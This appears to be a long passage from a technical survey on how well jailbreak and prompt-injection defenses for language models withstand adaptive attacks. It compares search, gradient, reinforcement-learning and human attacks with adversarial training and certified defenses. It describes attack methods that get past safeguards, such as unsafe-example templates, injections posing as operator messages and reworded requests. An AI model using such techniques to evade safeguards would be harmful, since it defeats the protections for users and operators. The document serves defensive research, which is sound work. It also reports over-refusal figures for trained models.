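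$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x),$$

along with an ordinary loss that preserves the model's usefulness. The first loss directly opposes GCG's objective. GCG succeeded for 5.9% of requests on R2D2, compared with 31.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in the same tests.

*HarmBench* also warned that the protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG. TAP, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another, succeeded 61% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues' usual template succeeded for only 12% of requests on R2D2, even with the random search and a good starting point. They then switched to a template containing an example of unsafe behavior for the model to imitate, which succeeded for 90% of requests without search and 100% with it.

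R2D2's resistance to GCG may have been partly real. The 12% result is consistent with a model on which few suffixes work when they follow a request in the usual format. But the low GCG score was a very poor predictor of whether other kinds of prompts would work, and the attack that showed this needed almost no optimization.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues ran the largest set of adaptive attacks on language model defenses. They attacked 12 defenses, including circuit breakers and RPO, discussed earlier, and chose for each the methods they thought most likely to work. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, or human attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

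Ten of the 12 tests concerned prompt injection. Many used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and messages while an attacker plants text in the data the agent reads. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new attempts after reading earlier ones and their results, and a second model scored the attempts from 1 to 10. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per task.

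AgentDojo's fixed attack had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, an earlier defense of the same type, failed in every case against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. Against Data Sentinel, which plants a secret key to detect hijacking, the attacker swapped one task for another with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

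The table shows the remaining defenses, which are added to an existing model. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four are separate detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
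|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack is nearly useless as a test. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so it can't show whether any defense helped that model.

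The defenses counted as broken also had a wide range of outcomes. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks with PIGuard running, compared with 74% without it. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on prompting add no robustness. With 80 test scenarios, the drop is larger than sampling error would explain, but results also vary a lot between runs of the search. The researchers believe that a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it, and most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

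### People against programs

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in Nasr and colleagues' contest by writing prompt injections for AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. They beat every challenge. In a few challenges the success rate rounds to 0.0%, so fewer than one in 2,000 submissions worked.

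The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds could try independently and the search ran only once per scenario. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the experiment shows that a large group of people finds attacks that a single automated run misses, but it is weak evidence that a skilled person beats the search.

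Several AI attackers also find more successful attacks than one. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. Together, the three models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, but they ran one only against RPO, where it nearly always succeeded. Their study therefore doesn't measure how often such attacks fail. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives one reason these attacks are poorly suited to injections. Jailbreak methods are designed to elicit words of agreement, but hijacking an agent requires making it send a correctly formed command to one of its tools.

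### Whether the researchers picked easy targets

How much we can infer from past cases depends on how they were chosen. If the 12 defenses had been drawn at random, breaking all 12 would let us be 95% confident that at least 78% of such defenses are breakable, since $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. But Nasr and colleagues picked them to cover a range of techniques, and the 13 image defenses from 2020 were chosen to be instructive. Breaking a defense also makes a better paper than failing to break one, so failed attempts may go unpublished.

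Athalye and colleagues' sample is the least open to this objection. They tested all nine white-box defenses at one conference that came without a proof, whether or not they looked weak, and at least partly broke seven. Croce and Hein's survey was also broad, and it found that about three-quarters of the published figures were off by 10 points or less. However, their attacks were not adaptive, and many of the classifiers they tested used adversarial training, the one approach with a good record.

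Nasr and colleagues also left out plan-then-execute systems, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so planted text can't add new ones. They skipped these defenses because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine differently defended systems against an AI attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts.

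The inference from past failures thus applies to defenses that depend on a neural network's judgment. Code that limits what an agent can do reliably prevents damage in some settings, but it doesn't make the model more robust, and the same prompts may still fool it.

### Readable instructions and unreadable suffixes

Most of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study were fluent text. Some presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before helping the user, and others imitated messages from the system's operator. These attacks prove that adversarial prompts exist for these defenses, but they aren't evidence that working suffixes of random-looking tokens also exist.

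They are also an uncertain guide to jailbreaks. In many AgentDojo tests, the planted instruction is harmless in itself, such as sending someone a short greeting. A model that obeys it has followed instructions from the wrong source, which is a different failure from explaining how to build a weapon. An injection takes advantage of a model's training to follow instructions, while a jailbreak has to overcome its training to refuse. Only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, were tested as jailbreak defenses.

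Separate evidence shows that unreadable text can defeat defenses. *Claudini*'s optimized token sequences succeeded in every injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B. On Llama 2, Andriushchenko and colleagues' long, persuasive template failed until they added an optimized suffix, though the suffix might not have worked after a plain request.

### When attacks take more effort

A defense that fails can still make attackers work harder. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first success on Llama 3.3 70B and 37 on Meta-SecAlign, a version of that model fine-tuned as a defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes a newer defense and reports that successful attacks on it took a median of 19 rounds of optimization, compared with 11 on Meta-SecAlign.

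Neither increase matters much, because a program can send 37 queries in minutes. These medians also leave out failed attacks, so a defense that stopped all but the easiest attacks could have a lower median than one that only slowed attackers down. The success rate at a fixed, generous budget is a better measure, and the newer defense does well by it. The most effective of six adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on one model and 5% on another.

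Attackers can also do most of their searching in advance. They can use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against a defense, so that it needs only a few tries on each new target. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked this kind of training against a Llama model with Meta-SecAlign. The defense held up well at first, but the attack's success rate kept rising as training continued. An evaluation that ended early would have made the defense look much stronger.

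### Adaptive evaluations in 2026

An attack can be adaptive and still be weak. *PISmith* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 13 sets of tasks. Three search methods that adjusted their prompts to the model's replies averaged success rates of 11%, 16% and 21% with one try. RL-Hammer, an existing attacker trained with reinforcement learning, reached 48% with one try and 70% with ten, and PISmith's own trained attacker did better still. PISmith's attacker also used fewer queries than the search methods, so a shortage of queries doesn't explain their lower success rates.

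*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. A set of six fixed attacks succeeded on 28.9% of examples and a basic adaptive attack on 5.5%. PISmith succeeded on 94.0%, nearly as often as on the undefended model. A tester who tried only the fixed attacks and the basic adaptive one would have concluded that adapting to the defense didn't help.

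The same paper presents a defense that held up much better. It trains the model on injected inputs and scores each token of the reply by how likely the original model would have been to write it without the injection. PISmith trained a new attacker against this defense and succeeded on only 9.0% of examples, with ten tries at each.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on strong attacks generated during training. They then ran Nasr and colleagues' search attack with 800 attempts per task. It succeeded against their model on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate for any of three leading adaptive attacks against their model was 13.3%.

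The defenders ran these tests themselves, but the tests are unusually credible. Sizhe Chen also led the work on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign and so had already seen two defenses broken. A coauthor, Chawin Sitawarin, ran the search attack for Nasr and colleagues. Chen and colleagues mostly exclude gradient attacks, on the grounds that attackers won't have the weights and that filters can easily catch unreadable text, though they report better resistance to GCG in an appendix. Excluding these attacks is reasonable for protecting a product, but it leaves open how many unreadable prompts would work.

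Leading commercial models have also become harder to break. In tests by Jain, Hartmann and Li, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded after the attacker had adapted to the model's replies over 15 rounds. But these are averages, and in one scenario attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the other two models.

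The simple inductive argument doesn't apply to these results, because it concerns defenses that have only faced generic attacks. Defenses that survive strong adaptive attacks are a much smaller group with a mixed record. One is Madry and colleagues' image classifier, whose accuracy has fallen only slightly under better attacks. But researchers already had a simple gradient method that reliably found damaging changes to images, and they could use it both to train and to test the classifier. No text attack is that reliable. R2D2 is the nearest precedent in text, because its designers trained and tested it against the attack they considered most effective on robust models. A different prompt format broke it within months.

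## Whether adversarial training removes harmful prompts or only hides them

Adversarial training, the method behind Madry and colleagues' image classifier, has also produced the strongest evidence that language models' resistance to adversarial prompts can be real. But a model can do well in this training either by learning to answer adversarial prompts safely or by changing so that the training attack no longer finds the prompts that still elicit harmful answers.

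### Attacks made fresh during training

Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is the reply the model should give, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes an attacker may make. The inner problem is to find the change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked request. The search is then repeated on the adjusted model.

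With a perfect inner search, a low loss would show that no allowed change breaks the model on the training requests, but real searches can miss the worst change. If the search starts to fail late in training, $\Delta(x)$ may no longer contain harmful prompts, or training may have reshaped the loss so that this search misses them. Du and colleagues designed their trap tokens to have the second effect.

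Training on a fixed set of old attacks usually protects a model less than training on attacks generated during training, because the model can learn to recognize the old attacks and because every weight update changes which prompts work. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, trained Llama 3 both ways. With attacks generated during training, 25% of requests were broken by at least one of their test attacks, compared with 52.5% when the training attacks were generated in advance on the original model.

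### Perturbing embeddings to save compute

Generating text attacks during training takes a lot of compute. R2D2, the model trained on GCG suffixes, needed about 2,570 passes through the model for each attacked example, even with shortcuts. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, cut this to 20 by attacking the embeddings instead. Their method, CAT, lets the attacker move each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. It then lowers

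$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta),$$

where $y$ is always "Sorry, I can't do that" and $\hat y$ is a harmful reply. A further term preserves the model's behavior in ordinary conversations. A variant called CAPO drops that term and penalizes the model for drifting from its original version.

A region this small normally contains no other text, so only experiments can show whether the protection carries over to suffixes and rewordings. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with three attacks: GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks; and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. CAT considerably raised every model's average robustness. After CAPO training, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted all three attacks completely. A Gemma model trained with the CAPO loss but without perturbations became no more robust,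 so the perturbations were essential.

These tests are fairly informative because they attack the finished models with different kinds of attack from the one used in training. But PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, all versions of Gemma, so the correlation is weak evidence about other models or attacks.

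They also found a much simpler weakness. The training requests were nearly all commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". R2D2 refused "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". It also refused the harmless request "Tell me a story". Their own models were similarly sensitive to phrasing. At least some of the training had taught the models to refuse a style of sentence, so harmful requests phrased differently could still work.

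### Adding reworded requests

Dékány and colleagues tried to cover more of this space by combining text and embedding attacks. In half of the training batches, their method, MixAT, rewords each request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. In the rest, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusals.

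| Training | GCG | PAIR | Persuasive rewording | Any of the attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

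R2D2 resisted suffixes but not persuasion, and the model trained only on rewordings showed the reverse. Each training method removed, or at least hid, the prompts its own attack could find, but left many others. A tester who used only GCG would have ranked R2D2 first.

MixAT did much better on the combined measure. Its training included no suffixes, yet GCG's success rate fell from 85% to 12.5%, which suggests that some of the protection carries over between kinds of attack. The version trained with GCG suffixes also faced a stronger attack than the one it trained on, with 500 steps instead of 100. However, PAIR writes readable prompts much like the rewordings used in training, and GCG was run with its usual objective. Geisler and colleagues had already gotten other models to comply with many more requests by using an objective that rewards harmful replies, so 15% probably underestimates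 the share of requests that have a working prompt.

Even the standard attacks give unstable results. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded for 40% of requests on R2D2 and 10% on the CAT version of Zephyr. The table shows the reverse order, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. PAIR's results depend on the attacker model, its settings and chance, so one run isn't enough to tell which defense is better.

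### What the theory covers

A theoretical result helps explain why training on limited attacks might protect against broader ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and Wang (2025) argue that defending against suffixes of length $M$ only requires training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. If attackers quadruple their suffix length, the defender only needs to double the training length. They also compared suffix lengths on five real models using GCG.

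This would save a lot of compute, but the longer attack is still the same kind of suffix attack, so it doesn't cover rewordings. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on suffixes, also lost their robustness when the attacker put the tokens at the start of the prompt.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, address the harder question of why perturbing embeddings should help against text at all. They analyze a much simpler system than a chatbot. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear rule and one unsolved example. The model is a single layer of simplified attention that has to predict the missing answer. During training, an attacker may move the embedding of each solved example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves, each by up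 to $\rho$. The expected error under attack is then at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions.

Increasing $\epsilon$ shrinks the fraction, so a larger radius in embedding space gives a better guarantee in input space. But the constant remains, and Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model helps explain why. If the embedding matrix is fixed and $\epsilon$ keeps growing, the model's prediction shrinks toward zero whatever the examples are, so the model becomes robust by ignoring its input.

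The theorem also assumes normally distributed inputs and replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to analyze. The model it describes outputs a number, so nothing in it corresponds to a harmful reply. The result makes it plausible that the protection carries over, but it doesn't bound the success rate of attacks on a real chatbot. Fu and Wang also trained six real models, but they used the same radius for all of them, so they didn't test its predicted effect. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius on Gemma and found that larger values made the model more resistant to GCG but lowered its scores on general knowledge.

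*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a defense for classifiers that corrects the model's internal activations. Its theory shows that correcting only the last token's activations can fail, because attention can still carry the effect of earlier suffix tokens into the output. Correcting a whole window of suffix tokens worked much better.

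### Prompts outside the training data

Even a perfect inner search in adversarial training covers only prompts close to the requests in the training set. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Developers minimize the average worst-case loss over a finite dataset, but robustness depends on the average over all the prompts people might write.

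Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in text at any position, to find the missing prompts. They gave it the opening of a harmful reply and had it write prompts that could have come before. They tested 100 requests from another standard collection, JailbreakBench, on Llama 3. The diffusion prompts succeeded on 88% of requests with a CAT model and 77% with a MixAT model trained with GCG suffixes, while GCG succeeded on only 4% with each. A tester who relied on GCG would therefore have missed ordinary-looking prompts that worked for most requests. The diffusion prompts needed no gradients, and many that worked on one model also worked on others.

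Hu and colleagues then trained models on such diffusion prompts. For each harmful behavior in the training set, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the original model, and applied embedding attacks to those. After this training, called DAT, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama 3, compared with 77% after MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%. Both the diffusion prompts and the embedding attacks mattered. When they trained on the diffusion prompts without embedding attacks, Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 3.

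This is a real improvement on different requests, but the attack that had exposed the earlier models now resembled the training attack. Nobody knows whether another way of generating fluent prompts would expose DAT just as badly. Its theoretical guarantee doesn't rule that out. If the worst-case loss always lies between $-B$ and $B$, and $d$ is the average total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts and the real ones, then

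$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{real}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diffusion}}| \le 2Bd,$$

where each $\mathcal{R}$ is an average worst-case loss. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the inequality holds for any model. Nobody can measure $d$ directly, because the true distribution of prompts is unknown. And since $\mathcal{R}_{\text{real}}$ is an average over prompts people are likely to write, it can be very low while a vast number of unlikely prompts still work.

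Another approach is to concentrate on the hardest training examples. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaced the average loss with a formula that gives more weight to examples on which the attack does well. This lowered attack success rates for most of the methods they tried, but the change adds no new prompts, and they say it can't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. Their tests left out PAIR and persuasive rewording. By their measure, attacks on the CAT version of Zephyr succeeded 5% of the time on average. When Dékány and colleagues added rewording attacks and counted a request as broken if any attack worked, the figure was 70%.

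### Robustness gained by refusing more

Nearly all of these gains come with more refusals of harmless requests. On Llama 3, Dékány and colleagues found that the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 98% to 40% after MixAT training. Hu and colleagues measured a drop from 66% to 46% with DAT. One version of Zhang and colleagues' method cut the average success rate of their four attacks on Llama 3 to 0%, but that model answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless queries.

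Training can also make a model's answers worse. Fu and Wang had an AI judge compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral won 91% of these comparisons before CAT training and 16% afterward, while GCG's success rate fell from 75% to 7%. A model that gives bad answers to ordinary questions may well give bad answers to harmful ones too, so better judgment about harm probably doesn't explain the whole drop in GCG's success rate.

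Extra refusals don't explain all the robustness, because the models that refused most weren't always the hardest to break. On Zephyr, MixAT answered more harmless requests than CAT did and was far harder to break, so it must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. DAT's advantage over CAT on Llama 3 isn't due to refusals either, because both answered 46% of XSTest.

But Hu and colleagues also tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original model. It was then only about as robust against the diffusion prompts as the earlier adversarial training methods. In their main results, CAT stopped 12% of those attacks and MixAT stopped 23%. Most of DAT's protection against fluent prompts therefore depends on refusing more requests overall.

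### Training on strong prompt injections

The most convincing results so far come from prompt injection, where the model should ignore planted instructions rather than refuse a request. Chen and colleagues generated new attacks throughout the training of their SecPO model, which largely withstood Nasr and colleagues' search attack. For each training example, an attacker model proposed eight injections per round, the model in training responded, and a judge scored the results. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, Chen and colleagues trained the model on the highest-scoring injection.

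They also changed the loss. Let $x$ be the user's task with clean data and $x'$ the same task with an injection. The reply $y_w$ does the user's task, while $y_l$ follows the injection. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training, SecPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

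where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The usual loss, DPO, has $x'$ in the denominators as well. It therefore keeps the model close to the way the original behaves when injected, which is exactly the behavior the defender wants to change. SecPO instead compares the model with the original's behavior on clean data.

After Llama-3.1-8B was trained with DPO on simple, fixed injections, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded on 89.1% of examples. The rate fell to 29.2% when the injections were generated during training, and to 12.3% when the new loss was also used.

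After about 30 of the roughly 75 weight updates, the search used in training rarely found an effective injection. But when Chen and colleagues ran three other adaptive attacks on the finished model, the attacks succeeded on 12.3%, 12.2% and 7.0% of examples. Two of these attacks had up to 800 attempts, and the third trained a new attacker model against the defense. Effective injections therefore still existed, and the training search was too weak to find most of them.

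The same tests also show that the training protected the model against much more than the attack used in training. The three attacks had succeeded on nearly every example against the original model, but failed on about nine in ten after training, even though they were stronger than the training attack, used different methods and adapted to the trained model. GCG's unreadable suffixes succeeded on 5.8% of examples. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, an adaptive attack that writes instructions onto images never succeeded in three sets of tests with up to 1,600 attempts, although it had succeeded at least 77% of the time on Meta-SecAlign. A defense that only disrupted one search method would be unlikely to resist so many others this well.

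The Qwen model is also an exception to the rule about fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues trained it on injections saved from the Llama run, and Nasr and colleagues' search then succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% against Meta-SecAlign. These injections were probably better training material than most fixed sets because the search had found them on a model that was already becoming robust. The training loss still mattered a lot, since DPO with the same injections only lowered the success rate to 60.9%.

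On six tests of ordinary ability, the average score barely changed for either model. SecPO rewards the model for doing the user's task, so the model can't do well by refusing everything. It also receives labels showing which text is trusted, so it doesn't have to identify harmful requests. A jailbreak is in the user's own message, so these labels don't help against it. SecPO is therefore good evidence that training can make a language model more robust, but the same method might not work nearly as well against jailbreaks.

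### Why embedding training didn't help SecPO

Chen and colleagues also tried attacking embeddings during training, which takes less computation. They added ten free vectors to each injection and optimized them for five or ten steps before updating Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Across six configurations, which varied the number of steps and the placement of the vectors, fixed injections then succeeded on 2.2% to 7.0% of examples, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text injections alone. Some of the models also became much less capable. In one configuration, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 46.5% to 25.9%.

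This seems to contradict Xhonneux and colleagues, who found that training on embedding attacks made models much more robust to text attacks, but the two papers used different baselines. Xhonneux and colleagues compared their models mainly with undefended ones, while Chen and colleagues compared theirs with a model already trained on text injections. The fixed injections had succeeded for 98.1% of examples on the undefended Llama model, so all six configurations did much better than no defense.

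The training attacks differed too. CAT slightly shifts the embeddings of a harmful request and trains the model to refuse it. Chen and colleagues inserted extra vectors into a prompt injection and trained the model to continue with the user's task. A method could easily help with one of these and not the other.

The fixed injections were also a poor test of which training method was better. The model trained on fixed text injections scored 1.8% on them, but adaptive attacks broke it on 85% to 95% of examples. A configuration that scored 2.2% could be much more robust than that model or no more robust at all. Chen and colleagues had good reason to choose text attacks for their own defense, but nobody will know whether embedding training protects against strong injections until someone runs adaptive attacks on those six models.

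## Proofs and estimates that do not rely on an attack

Even the most robust adversarially trained models have only withstood the attacks that somebody tried. Researchers can also study robustness without attacking a model, by proving that no input in a stated set causes a failure, testing every input in the set, or estimating what share of inputs fail.

### A certificate from erasing tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee of the first type, called a certificate, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their procedure, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the model to label text as harmful or safe. To protect against suffixes of up to $d$ tokens, the procedure works as follows.

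1. It runs the filter on the whole prompt.
2. It erases the last token and runs the filter on what remains, then repeats this until it has erased $d$ tokens.
3. If the filter labels any of these $d+1$ texts harmful, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

Suppose an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the texts the filter checks is then exactly $P$. If the filter recognizes $P$ as harmful, the procedure catches the attack whatever tokens $\alpha$ contains. For harmful requests drawn from a dataset or distribution $\mathcal{H}$, the theorem is

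$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha|\le d,$$

where each function is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe".

A tester therefore only has to measure the filter on plain requests. Llama 2, used as the filter, recognized 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, recognized all of 120 test requests. The guarantee comes from the erasing. Without it, a GCG attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

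The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. For a 40-token prompt and $d = 20$, the procedure checks 21 texts if the tokens can only be a suffix, and 611 if they can be one block anywhere in the prompt. If the attacker can scatter them, it has to check about 620 billion. With DistilBERT, protecting against just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

The theorem covers only requests that the filter recognizes as harmful before any tokens are added, and an attacker can choose a request that the filter misses. The theorem also assumes that the attacker only adds a few tokens, so it doesn't apply when the attacker translates the request or rewrites it as a spy story. It therefore doesn't cover most of the fluent prompts that broke adversarially trained models.

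The procedure also has to block every short continuation of a harmful request, even when the full prompt is harmless. For example, it has to block "How do I build a bomb shelter" because erasing the last word leaves a harmful request. In suffix mode, the procedure correctly labeled at least 97% of harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, but perhaps few of those prompts began with a harmful request.

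Erase-and-check supports one of the four meanings of robustness, absence, which is the claim that no working suffix exists up to a given length. This support covers only the filter and model together, and only requests the filter recognizes as harmful. Any number of suffixes may still work against the model without the filter.

### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly replacing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix lowered its success rate to below 1%. Their defense, *SmoothLLM*, exploits this fragility by making $N$ copies of each prompt, randomly changing a share $q$ of the characters in each, and collecting the model's replies. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority.

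The guarantee assumes that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Let the prompt have $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and let the defense change $M$ characters per copy. The chance that a copy is harmless is then the chance that at least $k$ of the changes land in the suffix:

$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M}.$$

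The defense succeeds if at least half of the copies are harmless, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changes per copy and $k = 8$, $\alpha$ is about 0.86. With ten copies, the defense succeeds 99.9% of the time. If an attacker finds a sturdier suffix that still works in 70% of the copies, the defense succeeds only 15% of the time. Both calculations are correct, but neither rules out a search for sturdier suffixes.

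*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that the assumption is false even for ordinary attacks. As they changed more characters in prompts produced by GCG and PAIR, the success rate fell gradually toward a small positive number instead of dropping to zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that a suffix with at least $k$ changed characters works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve gives $\varepsilon = 0.05$ at $k = 6$.

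This is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ comes from measuring suffixes that existing attacks found. The certificate therefore depends on those attacks, which a certificate is supposed to avoid. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive version of GCG that optimizes a 20-token suffix through the whole defended system. Three undefended models refused none of the 50 attacked requests. With SmoothLLM, they refused 62% to 68%. Robey and colleagues had described SmoothLLM as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks, but about a third of the replies in this test were not refusals.

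Chen, Wei and colleagues believe that the true robustness is even lower, because random changes make it hard for an optimizer to tell whether a swap helped. Image defenses that obfuscated their gradients had the same effect. SmoothLLM's guarantee shows that fragile suffixes will usually fail, but not how many sturdier ones exist, so it doesn't support the claim that adversarial prompts are absent.

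### Certificates without an assumption about the attacker

The same paper also proves guarantees for a detector that labels prompts as harmful. These guarantees hold for any substitution of a few tokens. The simplest version masks each token with probability $\beta$ and averages the detector's score over many masked copies of the prompt. Let $p_A$ be this average for a harmful request.

Suppose an attacker changes $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover all of them, and the masked copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. In the worst case, the attack fools the detector on all other copies. Those copies make up a share $1-\beta^d$ of the total, so they can have contributed at most that much to $p_A$. The average score under attack is therefore at least

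$$p_A - (1-\beta^d).$$

If this is above the detector's threshold, no change of $d$ tokens can hide the request.

The guarantee weakens quickly as $d$ grows. Chen, Wei and colleagues drew a million masked copies per request and set the threshold at 0.000046. At a masking rate of $\beta = 0.25$, the formula can't certify more than seven tokens, even if the detector flags every copy. They certified an average of 6.57 tokens for a detector based on Llama 3, in a test where the changes fell outside a fixed opening. Certifying 20 tokens at the same masking rate would take about five trillion copies and a far lower threshold. Masking half of the tokens raised the average to 12.35 but left the detector less text to judge.

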